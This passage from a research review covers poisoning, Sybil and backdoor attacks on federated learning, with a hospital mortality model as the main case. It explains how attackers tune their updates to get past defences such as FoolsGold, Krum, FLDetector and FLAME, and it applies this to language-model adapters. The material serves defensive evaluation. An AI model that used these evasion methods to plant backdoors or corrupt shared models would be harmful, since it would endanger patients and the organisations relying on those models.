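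With label-flipping Sybils at 50 per cent, the AUC fell to 0.113, well below chance. The model usually ranked patients who died as being at lower risk than patients who survived. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.887, close to that of an honestly trained model.

Norm clipping relies on harmful updates being unusually long. The random lists were, but label-flipping Sybils trained in the same way as honest hospitals, and clipping did no better against them than plain FedAvg. Clipping withstood ten identical Sybils partly because of how the software chose the length limit, which was the median update length. With ten honest and ten Sybil updates, there are two middle lengths, and the software used the lower one, which came from an honest hospital. With fifteen Sybils, the median length came from a Sybil and the AUC fell to 0.435.

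FoolsGold assumes that Sybils resemble one another more than honest participants do. If the noise has strength $\sigma$ relative to the shared list, the cosine similarity between two Sybils' lists is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Identical Sybils have $\sigma = 0$ and a similarity of 1, so FoolsGold gave them no weight, even when they made up 60 per cent of participants. The varied Sybils in the table used $\sigma = 1$, which lowers the similarity to 0.5. The honest hospitals' updates were more similar than that because they reflected the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. With five varied Sybils, the attackers' share of the weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26.

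The label-flipping Sybils all started from the same shared model and trained towards the same wrong answers, so their updates were similar. FoolsGold gave them less than 4 per cent of the weight in every round. The study didn't test label-flipping Sybils that also vary their updates.

No single amount of noise defeated every rule. With ten Sybils and $\sigma$ at 0.1 or 0.3, the median still scored 0.500, but Krum and FoolsGold stayed near 0.89. An attacker who knew which rule the server used could choose the noise to match.

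### What the gate's scores establish

The gate's scores stay steady because it refuses the Sybils, which have no credentials, so the server trains with the same ten hospitals as it would without an attack. The set-up guaranteed this refusal, as it did for the tampered submissions in the iGRAIL experiment.

The runs do show that the software follows its rules. The registry rejected all 15,785 commitments from Sybils and all 385 attempts by Sybils to approve themselves. But it failed to record 3 of 31,500 commitments from approved participants, and each failure caused a participant to miss a round. Tertulino and colleagues attribute these failures to temporary errors on the machine running the ledger.

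The update checks were tested against Sybils already taking part, and the gate against Sybils that the issuer had never approved. If an issuer mistakenly approved ten fictitious hospitals, the gate would let them all in, and the model would be as exposed as it is without a gate.

Some of the results could not have been predicted from the experiment's design. For example, with 33 per cent Sybils, the median alone was more accurate than the gate with FedAvg, scoring 0.892 against 0.873. The researchers attribute the gap to FedAvg, because the gate admitted every honest hospital. In runs without an attack, the AUC peaked within the first ten rounds and then drifted down, probably because the hospitals overfitted their own records. Stopping at the round that did best on separate validation data raised the score to 0.889.

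### When an approved hospital reverses its labels

In another experiment, the largest hospital reversed its own labels from round 10, and there were no Sybils. The hospital had a valid credential, so the gate admitted its updates, as its rules required.

| Combination | No attack | Largest hospital | Two largest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with FedAvg | 0.872 | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Gate with median | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.893 |

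The 0.746 is an average over three runs, each with a different random split of the patients. The runs ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480, so the attack badly damaged one model and barely affected the other two. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, the results were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. A consortium that tried this attack only once could easily have concluded that FedAvg was safe.

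The median's main condition is that attackers are a minority, and this held with one or two attackers among ten hospitals. The median also gives each hospital equal weight regardless of its sample count, which may have helped, since the largest hospital held 19 per cent of all admissions in one of the random divisions. The experiment didn't include an average with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the median's advantage comes from equal weighting.

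Tertulino and colleagues recommend the gate followed by a robust rule as the default, and plain FedAvg only if the consortium trusts every approved hospital. This makes sense because the gate reduces the number of attackers and the median limits what the remaining ones can do. But the test of the median was mild. The insiders declared their true sample counts, did not coordinate, and did not design their updates to get past the median, and no attacker tried to plant a backdoor.

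The simulated hospitals were also more alike than real ones would be, because all the records come from one hospital system and reflect its coding practices and mix of patients. Honest updates from separate institutions could differ more, which would widen the range in which the median could fall. The model is a test bed for defences rather than a clinical tool. It has only 4,225 parameters, and two of its seven inputs, the numbers of diagnoses and procedures, are complete only when a patient leaves hospital.

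Each result is an average of three to five runs, which is enough to establish the collapses but not to rank the defences that scored between 0.87 and 0.90.

### Two independent experiments

Identity checks can also help after an update check has caught an attacker. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers that return after the server expels them. Twenty participants trained a model to predict diabetes from 70,692 survey responses. The attackers began with crude random noise, and those the server detected and disconnected came back with a subtler attack.

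Final accuracy was 0.505 with Krum alone and 0.581 with the trimmed mean alone. When the server also checked identities and refused anyone it had expelled, accuracy rose to 0.74 with Krum and 0.746 with the trimmed mean. The two kinds of check depended on each other, because the server had no grounds to refuse an attacker until the update check had detected it, and the update check alone could not keep an expelled attacker from returning.

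The result assumes that an expelled attacker keeps its old identity. In Szeląg and colleagues' protocol, a participant announces its own identity and the server issues a matching key, so an attacker could apparently return under a new name. The researchers expect the method to work best where identities are hard to change, as in some cloud systems. Hospitals with vetted credentials would meet that condition.

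Wynn, Mollajafari and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain-Based AI Intelligent Systems in Healthcare*, tested admission on a larger scale, with 100 participants, of which 7, 50 or 93 were Sybils. Sybils without valid signatures could not register. Those that generated their own keys all registered, but none received the administrator's approval needed to download the model or submit an update.

This supports the view that vetting, rather than key pairs, stops Sybils. Registering cost the attacker about £0.45 per identity, or £41.95 for all 93, which is too little to deter an attacker. The simulation assumed that the administrator could tell honest applicants from false ones, so these Sybils had no more chance of getting in than those in the TBFL study.

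Wynn and colleagues tested insider attacks separately, with three or five participants and a data set of 570 tumour samples. One participant reversed 30 per cent of its labels. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. In one set-up with three participants, the attack lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.776, and a filter based on each participant's past scores raised it to 0.912.

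The results with five participants are harder to trust. The model scored 0.701 without an attack and at least 0.828 with one, which suggests that chance or some other difference between the runs mattered more than the attack. The versions of Krum and the trimmed mean tested here also used participants' F1 scores instead of their updates, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the usual versions perform.

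Both studies support the view of Tertulino and colleagues that identity checks add something statistical rules lack. Neither tested an identity gate and update checks against the same Sybil majority, so the main comparison still depends on the TBFL experiments.

### What the ledger costs

Ethereum charges for computation and storage in units called gas. One commitment used 46,873 gas, whatever the size of the model, because the registry stores only the hash. Tertulino and colleagues estimated the fees for ten hospitals, assuming a price of 3,000 US dollars per ether, Ethereum's currency. A gwei is a billionth of an ether. A rollup is a cheaper network that processes transactions separately and posts compressed data to the main chain.

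| | Ethereum | Arbitrum, a rollup |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per unit of gas | 20 gwei | 0.1 gwei |
| One round | $28.12 | $0.14 |
| 100 rounds | $2,812 | $14.06 |
| Typical wait for confirmation on a test network | 10.6 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The rollup figures leave out the fees for posting data to the main chain. The estimates also change quickly with the market. At 1 gwei, a round on Ethereum would cost $1.41. At 20 gwei, it would cost about $37 under new charging rules that Ethereum's Sepolia test network already uses.

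Local training took about 5 seconds per hospital in each round. On a ledger running on the same machine, a commitment added 0.05 seconds, or 1 per cent, but confirmation on Ethereum's test network took twice as long as the training. A consortium using Ethereum would have to start the next round while waiting for confirmation. Rejected requests fail before the network charges a fee, so fees don't discourage attackers from flooding the registry.

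### Would ordinary certificates do?

The same issuer could sign ordinary certificates, which the server could check through mutual TLS. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude Sybils just as well, at negligible cost and with milliseconds of delay. The two designs differ in who enforces the rule and who can check the record afterwards.

| | Certificates and mutual TLS | Ledger registry |
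|---|---|---|
| Who enforces admission | The server's operator | Every machine that runs the ledger |
| Where the record is | The operator's logs | The ledger, which all members can read |
| Several servers | Each needs its own trust settings | All share one list |
| Proof of who sent an update | Needs a separate signed log | Recorded commitments |
| Running cost | Negligible | Fees, or the upkeep of a private ledger |

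The ledger is most useful to hospitals that don't want to rely on one operator's records. They could see which updates the registry admitted and when the issuer revoked a credential, and a replacement server could take over the same list. But the hospitals would still have to trust the server to combine the admitted updates correctly, because checking that would require a further mechanism, such as an enclave.

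If the hospitals already accept one operator, Tertulino and colleagues consider certificates the simpler and cheaper choice. Signing updates would still give the consortium's auditors evidence of who sent each one.

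## Do update checks hold against attackers who know them?

The insiders in Tertulino and colleagues' experiment reversed their labels but did not try to get past the median. Real attackers might well try, because insiders often know which rule the server uses, and the code for common rules is public.

Testing a defence against old attacks can show that it fails, but not that it will stop new ones, because its designers may have built it around the attacks they knew. Krum, for example, has a mathematical proof behind it but failed against updates that Fang and colleagues designed to defeat it.

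### What a fair test has to specify

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 50 papers tested their defences. About 40 per cent used simple attacks such as random noise or swapped labels, and about half gave all participants the same mix of data. Roughly 30 per cent relied on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even weak defences look good. When 20 per cent of participants attacked a server that used the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on MNIST but by as much as 50 per cent on CIFAR-10.

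Khan and colleagues recommend adaptive testing, in which each defence faces attacks tailored to it. The results are hard to interpret unless the paper reporting them also states what the attackers know and how much influence they have.

Attackers may know the server's rule, the honest updates, both or neither. In Khan and colleagues' own experiments, the attackers know the rule and usually all the honest updates, a worst case that few real attackers could match. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) assume attackers who know neither, so a defence that fails in their tests has failed against a fairly weak opponent.

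Attackers' influence depends on more than their number. The well-known distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger into pieces, and each attacker trains on one piece. Its inventors reported that this worked better than one attacker with the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that the split version also used more attackers. They found no earlier study that gave the same attackers the whole trigger for comparison, so they ran one, with 875 training runs on image models. Adding attackers raised the attack's success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. When both versions had the same amount of tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

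Lian and colleagues describe an attacker's budget with five numbers:

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\ U,\ P,\ \Omega,\ Q)$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of attackers, $U$ the number of malicious updates they submit for aggregation, $P$ the number of poisoned examples behind those updates, $\Omega$ their total weight in the aggregate, and $Q$ the total number of trigger pixels. The number of updates can matter as much as the number of attackers. In one set-up, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the result for four attackers.

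Coding errors can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Dao and colleagues found that mistakes in the published code of 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, seriously weakened the defence it was supposed to beat. When they corrected an error in another attack, A3FL, its success dropped significantly.

### Rankings change when the data are uneven

The largest of these comparisons, *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with even and uneven data. Participants sent an update either after a single training step or after several passes over their data. The study used existing attacks without tailoring them to each defence, so its results are better evidence that a defence is weak than that it is strong.

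The table shows accuracy on MNIST in per cent, averaged over the attacks meant to lower it. Without an attack, the average across defences was between 91.4 and 98.5 per cent. DnC is a filter that finds the direction in which updates differ most and removes the updates furthest along it.

| Defence | Single step, even data | Single step, uneven data | Several passes, even data | Several passes, uneven data |
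|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 75.1 | 56.5 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.8 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 97.6 | 74.5 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 85.9 | 70.9 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 85.9 | 59.7 |
| FoolsGold | 85.1 | 81.1 | 73.4 | 41.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 72.0 | 45.8 |

When data was spread evenly across participants and each update came from a single training step, four defences scored above 90 per cent. When data was spread unevenly, only FLTrust stayed close to its earlier score, and the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than plain averaging. FoolsGold rose to second place, which fits its assumption that honest participants differ from one another. But its score fell to 41.5 per cent when participants made several passes over their data, so its improvement also depended on the training procedure.

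FLTrust's lead depends on the server having clean root data. Dao and colleagues left defences that need such data out of their tests because they consider the requirement incompatible with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

On CIFAR-10 with single-step updates, DnC and FLAME scored about 75 per cent on evenly distributed data, compared with 71 for the median. On unevenly distributed data, they fell to about 52 per cent, below the median at 61.0 and norm clipping at 63.5.

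The ranking also depends on what the attacker wants. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Against backdoors and other targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Krum had the second-lowest average attack success rate, 9.0 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for FLTrust and 57.9 per cent for plain averaging. A hospital consortium will have uneven data and won't know the attacker's aim in advance, so it can't choose a defence from a single ranking.

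### One large attack or many small ones

Dao and colleagues tested backdoors on a model that had already learned its task. In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server picked ten participants per round. In the main test, the malicious participants trained on poisoned data whenever the server picked them, for 300 rounds. In another, they attacked in a single round and scaled up their updates. The A3FL and IBA attacks, which adjust the trigger to suit the model, also ran for 300 rounds. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

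| Defence | Fixed trigger, 300 rounds | Fixed trigger, single round | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 99.4 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.0 | 64.5 | 60.8 |

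The trimmed mean stopped the sudden attack almost completely but failed against the slow one, and Krum did the reverse. An attacker who knew which rule was in use could choose the attack it failed to stop, without needing a new one.

The robust learning rate, which is meant to reverse the direction of malicious changes, looks best overall, but the figures for the 300-round attacks are averages over the last 30 rounds. The slow attack with a fixed trigger peaked at 100 per cent against this defence, so the operators' risk would depend on which round's model they released.

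The results for IBA overstate how badly the defences failed. Triggers of this kind already fooled the model up to 60 per cent of the time before any attacker sent a poisoned update. They exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained model also has, which no check on incoming updates can remove.

### The assumptions that attackers break

Many defences assume that harmful updates stand out. MinSum, an attack in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, keeps its updates about as close to the honest ones as those are to each other. On MNIST, with even data and single-step updates, the defences averaged 87.9 per cent accuracy under MinSum. With uneven data, where honest updates vary more, they averaged 26.0 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent without an attack. But MinSum assumes that the attackers can see the honest updates, which is hard if the participants encrypt them.

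Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On very uneven data, accuracy was 86 per cent without an attack, 59 per cent under a standard attack, and 51 per cent under an attack that recalculated its direction from the data in every round.

Another common assumption is that attackers are few. In a further MNIST test with 50 participants, Zhang, Liu and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24. Accuracy fell by about 35 per cent with Krum and 20 per cent with FLAME, but only about 1 per cent with FLTrust and DnC. Once attackers make up nearly half the participants, rules that look for the largest group of similar updates have little basis for telling honest updates from malicious ones, as the tests with Sybil hospitals also showed.

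If the server draws participants at random, the number of attackers has to stay within the check's limit in every round. When ten of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws ten per round, a round includes one attacker on average. Krum can tolerate three attackers among ten participants, and about 0.8 per cent of rounds exceed that. Over 300 rounds, this happens two or three times on average, with a 92 per cent chance of it happening at least once.

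In 2022, Cao and Gong studied an attack called MPAF, which uses fake participants to pull the shared model towards a poorly performing one. The attacker needs no training data and no knowledge of the honest updates. The attack reduced accuracy considerably even when the server used classical robust aggregation rules or norm clipping. A server that limits the size of each update therefore still needs to limit the number of identities.

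FoolsGold assumes that attackers send similar updates. When Dao and colleagues gave each malicious participant its own data, the slow backdoor succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time against FoolsGold, more often than against plain averaging. They observed that malicious updates trained on different data point in different directions, which probably explains why FoolsGold failed. In the hospital simulation, Sybils achieved a similar effect by each adding separate noise.

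Like the slow and sudden attacks, PoisonedFL, which Xie, Fang and Gong presented in 2025, exploits defences designed to catch harm within a single round. They argue that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because the attackers pushed in different directions from one round to the next. In PoisonedFL, the attackers push in the same direction throughout and need no knowledge of the honest participants. In experiments on five data sets, the attack broke eight defences and did more damage than seven earlier attacks. The researchers then designed new defences against PoisonedFL and adapted the attack to break those too.

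Finally, testing updates on ordinary examples works only if harmful updates noticeably lower accuracy. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a simple backdoor attack called BadNets lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2 to 69.7 per cent, but 74.2 per cent of inputs with the trigger got the attacker's label.

Overall accuracy can also hide general damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the training examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and then attacked the trimmed mean. The model still scored 48 per cent overall, mainly because it did well on the one large class, but its accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 27 per cent.

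Even a test that includes the trigger can miss part of a backdoor. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, models trained on separate pieces of a trigger also responded to a single piece. The best piece typically worked 86 per cent as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who removes only the full trigger's effect may leave several smaller triggers in place.

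### Do memory and combined tests help?

A server can look for slow attacks by comparing updates across rounds. FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and flags participants whose updates keep differing from the predictions. Against a standard attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged every attacker and no honest participants.

Khan and colleagues then designed an attack against FLDetector, in which malicious updates stay close to what it predicts. They tested the attack on four data sets, with two training procedures and four shares of attackers from 5 to 20 per cent. FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of the 32 combinations and caught all of them in only two. It also wrongly flagged up to 62 per cent of honest participants.

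Eight of those 20 failures were on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. FLDetector had already missed every attacker there under the standard attack, so those eight are little evidence of the tailored attack's effect. On MNIST, detection went from perfect under the standard attack to missing every attacker under the tailored one in seven of the eight combinations. These figures measure how many attackers escaped detection, not how much harm they did, and an attacker who has to stay close to the predictions may do less harm.

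FLDetector needs the same participants to return regularly, so it suits hospitals better than phones. Another method, centred clipping, stores only the previous round's combined update and limits how far each new update can move away from it. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, it improved average accuracy under attack by only four or five points over plain averaging. Those attacks were not designed to defeat centred clipping, so a tailored one might do more damage.

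Combining several tests forces an attacker to satisfy all of them at once. MESAS, which Krauß and Dmitrienko published in 2023, checks several measures of each update, such as its length and direction. An attacker who adjusts one measure may make another look suspicious. Krauß and Dmitrienko attacked MESAS with backdoors that adapted to several measures at once, and reported that it consistently detected them across three data sets. This is much better evidence than a test against old attacks, but designers want their own defence to survive, so an attack by an independent team would be a harder test.

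FLAME also combines several checks, and its results show why a second team should test a defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues rate it the best defence against backdoors. But in Dao and colleagues' slow attack with a fixed trigger, it caught only 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates, and 95.9 per cent of the updates it rejected were honest. The backdoor succeeded 84.2 per cent of the time, more often than with plain averaging.

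Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues include every participant in every round, whereas Dao and colleagues draw ten at a time and start the attack after the model has learned its task. At that stage, honest updates share little common progress and may look less alike than the attackers' updates. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

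Multi-Krum did much better in Dao and colleagues' tests, where the same backdoor had a success rate of 12.2 per cent against it. But the researchers gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a prediction. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so if the software implements the mathematics correctly, it doesn't need testing against adaptive attacks below that size.

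Khan and colleagues describe one such defence, Ensemble FL, which trains a model with each of many small groups of participants and has the models vote on each prediction. Ten hospitals, for example, form 45 pairs. A malicious hospital belongs to nine of them, so it can change at most nine votes. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so one malicious hospital can't overturn a lead of more than 18 votes, whatever it sends.

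Two malicious hospitals affect 17 pairs, so the lead has to exceed 34 votes, for example 40 to 5. Three affect 24 of the 45 pairs, which is more than half, so the guarantee no longer holds. Sybil identities count towards these limits too. The protection also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only two hospitals. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the federation, reaching 499,500 for 1,000 participants.

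CRFL, another certified defence, limits the size of the model's parameters, adds noise during training, and bases each prediction on several noisy copies of the model. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, targeted attacks on MNIST succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time against CRFL and 76.7 per cent against plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded more often against CRFL (63.4 per cent) than against plain averaging (57.9 per cent), and CRFL's accuracy was ten points lower. CRFL's proof applies only to attacks within a certain bound, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that ordinary attacks can exceed that bound. Operators would need to check whether the attacks they expect fall within the bound before relying on the certificate.

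### Evidence for language models

Khan and colleagues note that the papers they reviewed relied on image classification, even though language models had become popular. They tested a small model that predicts words in posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as participants. The server selected 50 users per round and combined their updates by plain averaging. An attack meant to lower accuracy did significant damage when 20 per cent of the users took part, but had no effect when fewer than 2 per cent did. This experiment did not test backdoors.

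Dao and colleagues' software also supports text tasks, but their main results are for images, and they chose models with fewer than 20 million parameters. A consortium therefore can't use their scores for Krum or FLAME to judge how well those rules would protect adapters for large language models.

Safe-FedLLM, the classifier-based defence for adapters, is closer to that setting. Its reported success in separating harmful from benign updates would be more convincing if attackers who knew the classifier had tried to train adapters it accepts. Such a test would also need to cover backdoors triggered by a topic or writing style, since an attacker on a text model isn't limited to a fixed mark like the patches in the image experiments.

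## How many attackers should be expected, and how many honest participants are rejected?

In most of the experiments described so far, attackers made up between 5 and 60 per cent of the participants. If real federations have far fewer attackers, some of the defences are unnecessary, and most of the updates they reject will come from honest participants.

### The argument that attackers are rare

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that large device federations face very few attackers. Leading attack papers assumed that up to 25 per cent of participants were compromised. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean up to 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.1 per cent for data poisoning, where the attacker only corrupts the data on a device, and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning,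 where the attacker breaks into the device and changes the update itself.

The reasons given for these limits are mostly economic. An attacker has to build or rent a network of hijacked phones, hide it from anti-malware services and rewrite its code whenever the app changes. Someone with that much access could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead. The limits come from surveys and discussions among experts rather than from measurements, and assume that the operator already keeps out Sybil identities.

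In simulations with up to 34,000 participants, attacks within these limits lowered accuracy by no more than about one point when the server used norm clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Clipping needs much less computation than the other two, so Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it sufficient. They also found that capping how much data each participant may contribute works well against data poisoning.

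Their claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is harder to accept. Model poisoning by 0.01 per cent of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 76.4 per cent on a set of shopping records. For a third data set, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results section.

These figures also use the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the simulated attacker sends an update so large that the model stops learning the first time the server picks a compromised device. If 0.01 per cent of devices are compromised and the server draws 50 per round, there is a 92 per cent chance that it picks one within 500 rounds. An operator would get the reported accuracy only by saving the best earlier model and restoring it.

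### Replies and later tests

Houmansadr later co-wrote *Fake or Compromised?*, which limits the low figures to well-protected applications. Attacker shares below 1 per cent fit Gboard or Siri, where an attacker has to take over real devices. If a federation draws on a social network full of false accounts, or runs on insecure software, fake participants can exceed 10 per cent of the total, because one computer can imitate many phones. Shares for internet-connected cameras and routers fall between these levels. An attacker can rent a few hijacked devices, copy their data, and use a generative model to produce similar data for many fake ones.

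Attacks do serious damage when a large share of participants is malicious. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), which presents the PoisonedFL attack, reports tests that added 240 fake participants to 1,200 genuine ones. In 29 of 45 cases, the resulting model performed close to random guessing or worse. *XFED* (2026) also reports that damage grows with the share of attackers. Against a defence called SignGuard, its attack had an impact of 22.5 when 5 per cent of participants were malicious. At 20 per cent, the impact was 73.2 and the model was nearly unusable.

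Other tests support Shejwalkar and colleagues. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that data poisoning by up to 5 per cent of participants hardly affected the detection of spam and malware. Even when 40 per cent of participants were malicious and each poisoned a quarter of its samples, accuracy fell by only 0.81 per cent for spam and 1.21 per cent for malware.

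These results all concern overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded backdoors, which may need fewer attackers. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested groups of attackers making up 0.5 to 5 per cent of participants. Smaller groups took longer, but still planted the backdoor if training went on long enough. The tests don't show what happens below 0.5 per cent, which is five times the proposed limit for data poisoning.

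In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoor attacks in which 1 to 10 of 100 participants were malicious. Their tests included uneven data, slow devices and failed connections, and the server chose ten participants at random in each round. Many earlier attacks assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. With random selection, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 participants to have at least four among the ten in 99 per cent of rounds.

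Under these conditions, several attacks became weak or erratic, and adding attackers didn't always make them stronger. One attack worked on tabular data only when ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. But several backdoors still worked well on images and text. Chen and colleagues used plain averaging, and 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed listed no defence against poisoning, so operators may need to add even simple defences themselves.

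### One hospital in ten

In a consortium of ten hospitals, a single attacker makes up 10 per cent of the participants and takes part in every round, so smaller non-zero shares cannot occur. Suppose each hospital independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised during the training. The expected share of attackers is then 1 per cent, but the consortium has about a 90 per cent chance of facing no attacker and about a 10 per cent chance of facing at least one. Its defence therefore has to withstand an attacker who supplies a tenth of the updates.

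Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in such a consortium. An outsider would have to keep access to a professionally maintained system for a long time, and a member that cheated would break its contract and might face prosecution. They therefore tested only poisoned records supplied by the institutions' customers or patients, in a federation of 50 institutions. These records had no effect, even when a few institutions received all of them, because the many honest institutions outweighed those few. In Tertulino and colleagues' simulation of only ten hospitals, one hospital that reversed its labels could still do serious damage under FedAvg.

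An attacker may also need to take part only briefly. In Dao and colleagues' tests, a backdoor sent in a single round nearly always worked against FedAvg. Contracts also don't prevent mistakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a server checking for bad updates can't distinguish deliberate corruption from a system failure. If new software at one hospital swaps "died" and "survived" in its exports, the error harms the model as an attack would.

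### Most rejected updates may be honest

Suppose a server receives 1,000 updates, one of them malicious. Its filter catches 95 per cent of malicious updates and rejects 5 per cent of honest ones. The filter will reject about 50 of the 999 honest updates and probably the malicious one.

In general, if $p$ is the share of updates that are malicious, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of honest updates it wrongly rejects, then

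$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table applies the same filter to 10,000 updates.

| Malicious share | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that a wrongly rejected participant can lose its reputation, payments and a place in future projects. The paper urges developers to consider whether excluding an honest participant does more harm than missing an attacker. If 0.1 per cent of updates are malicious, the filter rejects about 53 honest updates for each malicious one, so rejection is worthwhile only if accepting a malicious update does more than 53 times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. If 10 per cent are malicious,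 rejection is worthwhile even if accepting a malicious update does only half as much harm as rejecting an honest one.

The chance of a wrongful rejection also grows with the number of rounds. If an honest hospital has a 5 per cent chance of rejection in each of 50 rounds, and the errors are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of being rejected at least once. A rule that expelled members after one rejection would probably remove nearly the whole consortium. In practice, the same unusual hospitals are likely to be rejected repeatedly.

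Filters can have false alarm rates well above 5 per cent on uneven data. FLDetector's rate reached 62 per cent in Khan and colleagues' tests. Dao and colleagues tested FLAME against a slow backdoor, with about 10 per cent of updates malicious. Given that share, their results imply that FLAME rejected roughly 30 per cent of honest updates but only 11.5 per cent of malicious ones.

A high detection rate can hide the wrongful rejection of honest participants. *SMTFL* (2025) reports finding over 97.3 per cent of malicious participants across different data distributions, but its method misclassified more honest participants when the data were highly imbalanced. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing detectors for such errors. Yet one version of its own method accepts only models whose loss on synthetic data is below the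 median, which flags about half the participants even if all are honest.

### Who loses when the server rejects outliers?

*Attack of the Tails* tested how honest participants with rare examples fare. Ten honest participants and one attacker held pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labelled as trucks. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted an honest holder's update, but only when several honest holders were in the same round.

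In a second experiment, 90 participants held similar data, and one honest participant had 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this participant, and the model recognised WOW's planes poorly. Without a defence, the model recognised them better but also learned the backdoor. Krum rejects nearly every participant in each round, which does little harm when the chosen participant's data is similar to everyone else's, but nobody else had the WOW pictures.

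Touat and colleagues showed that classical robust rules may also filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, particularly those from minority groups, according to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), a mathematical analysis of such rules, likewise acknowledges that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives.

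Rules that don't reject whole participants can also disadvantage minorities. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a "fairness collapse" under median aggregation, even though the data was spread evenly. It predicts that uneven data will make this worse, but the tests covered only one data set of network traffic and no robust rule besides the median. The paper also notes that poor detection of a rare class may instead result from too few examples. To find out whether a defence is responsible, a consortium has to train with and without it and compare the results for each group.

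Average accuracy does not measure fairness. In a small experiment, *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) found that fairness can worsen much faster than accuracy as participants' data become more different.

### Alternatives to rejection

The server can reduce a suspicious update's weight instead of rejecting it. If it halves the weight of one of ten equally weighted hospitals, that hospital's share falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. An honest rare-disease centre keeps some influence this way, but so does an attacker. The attacker can also make up for the lower weight by doubling the size of its update, unless the server rescales updates, as Lidin and colleagues did in their open training runs.

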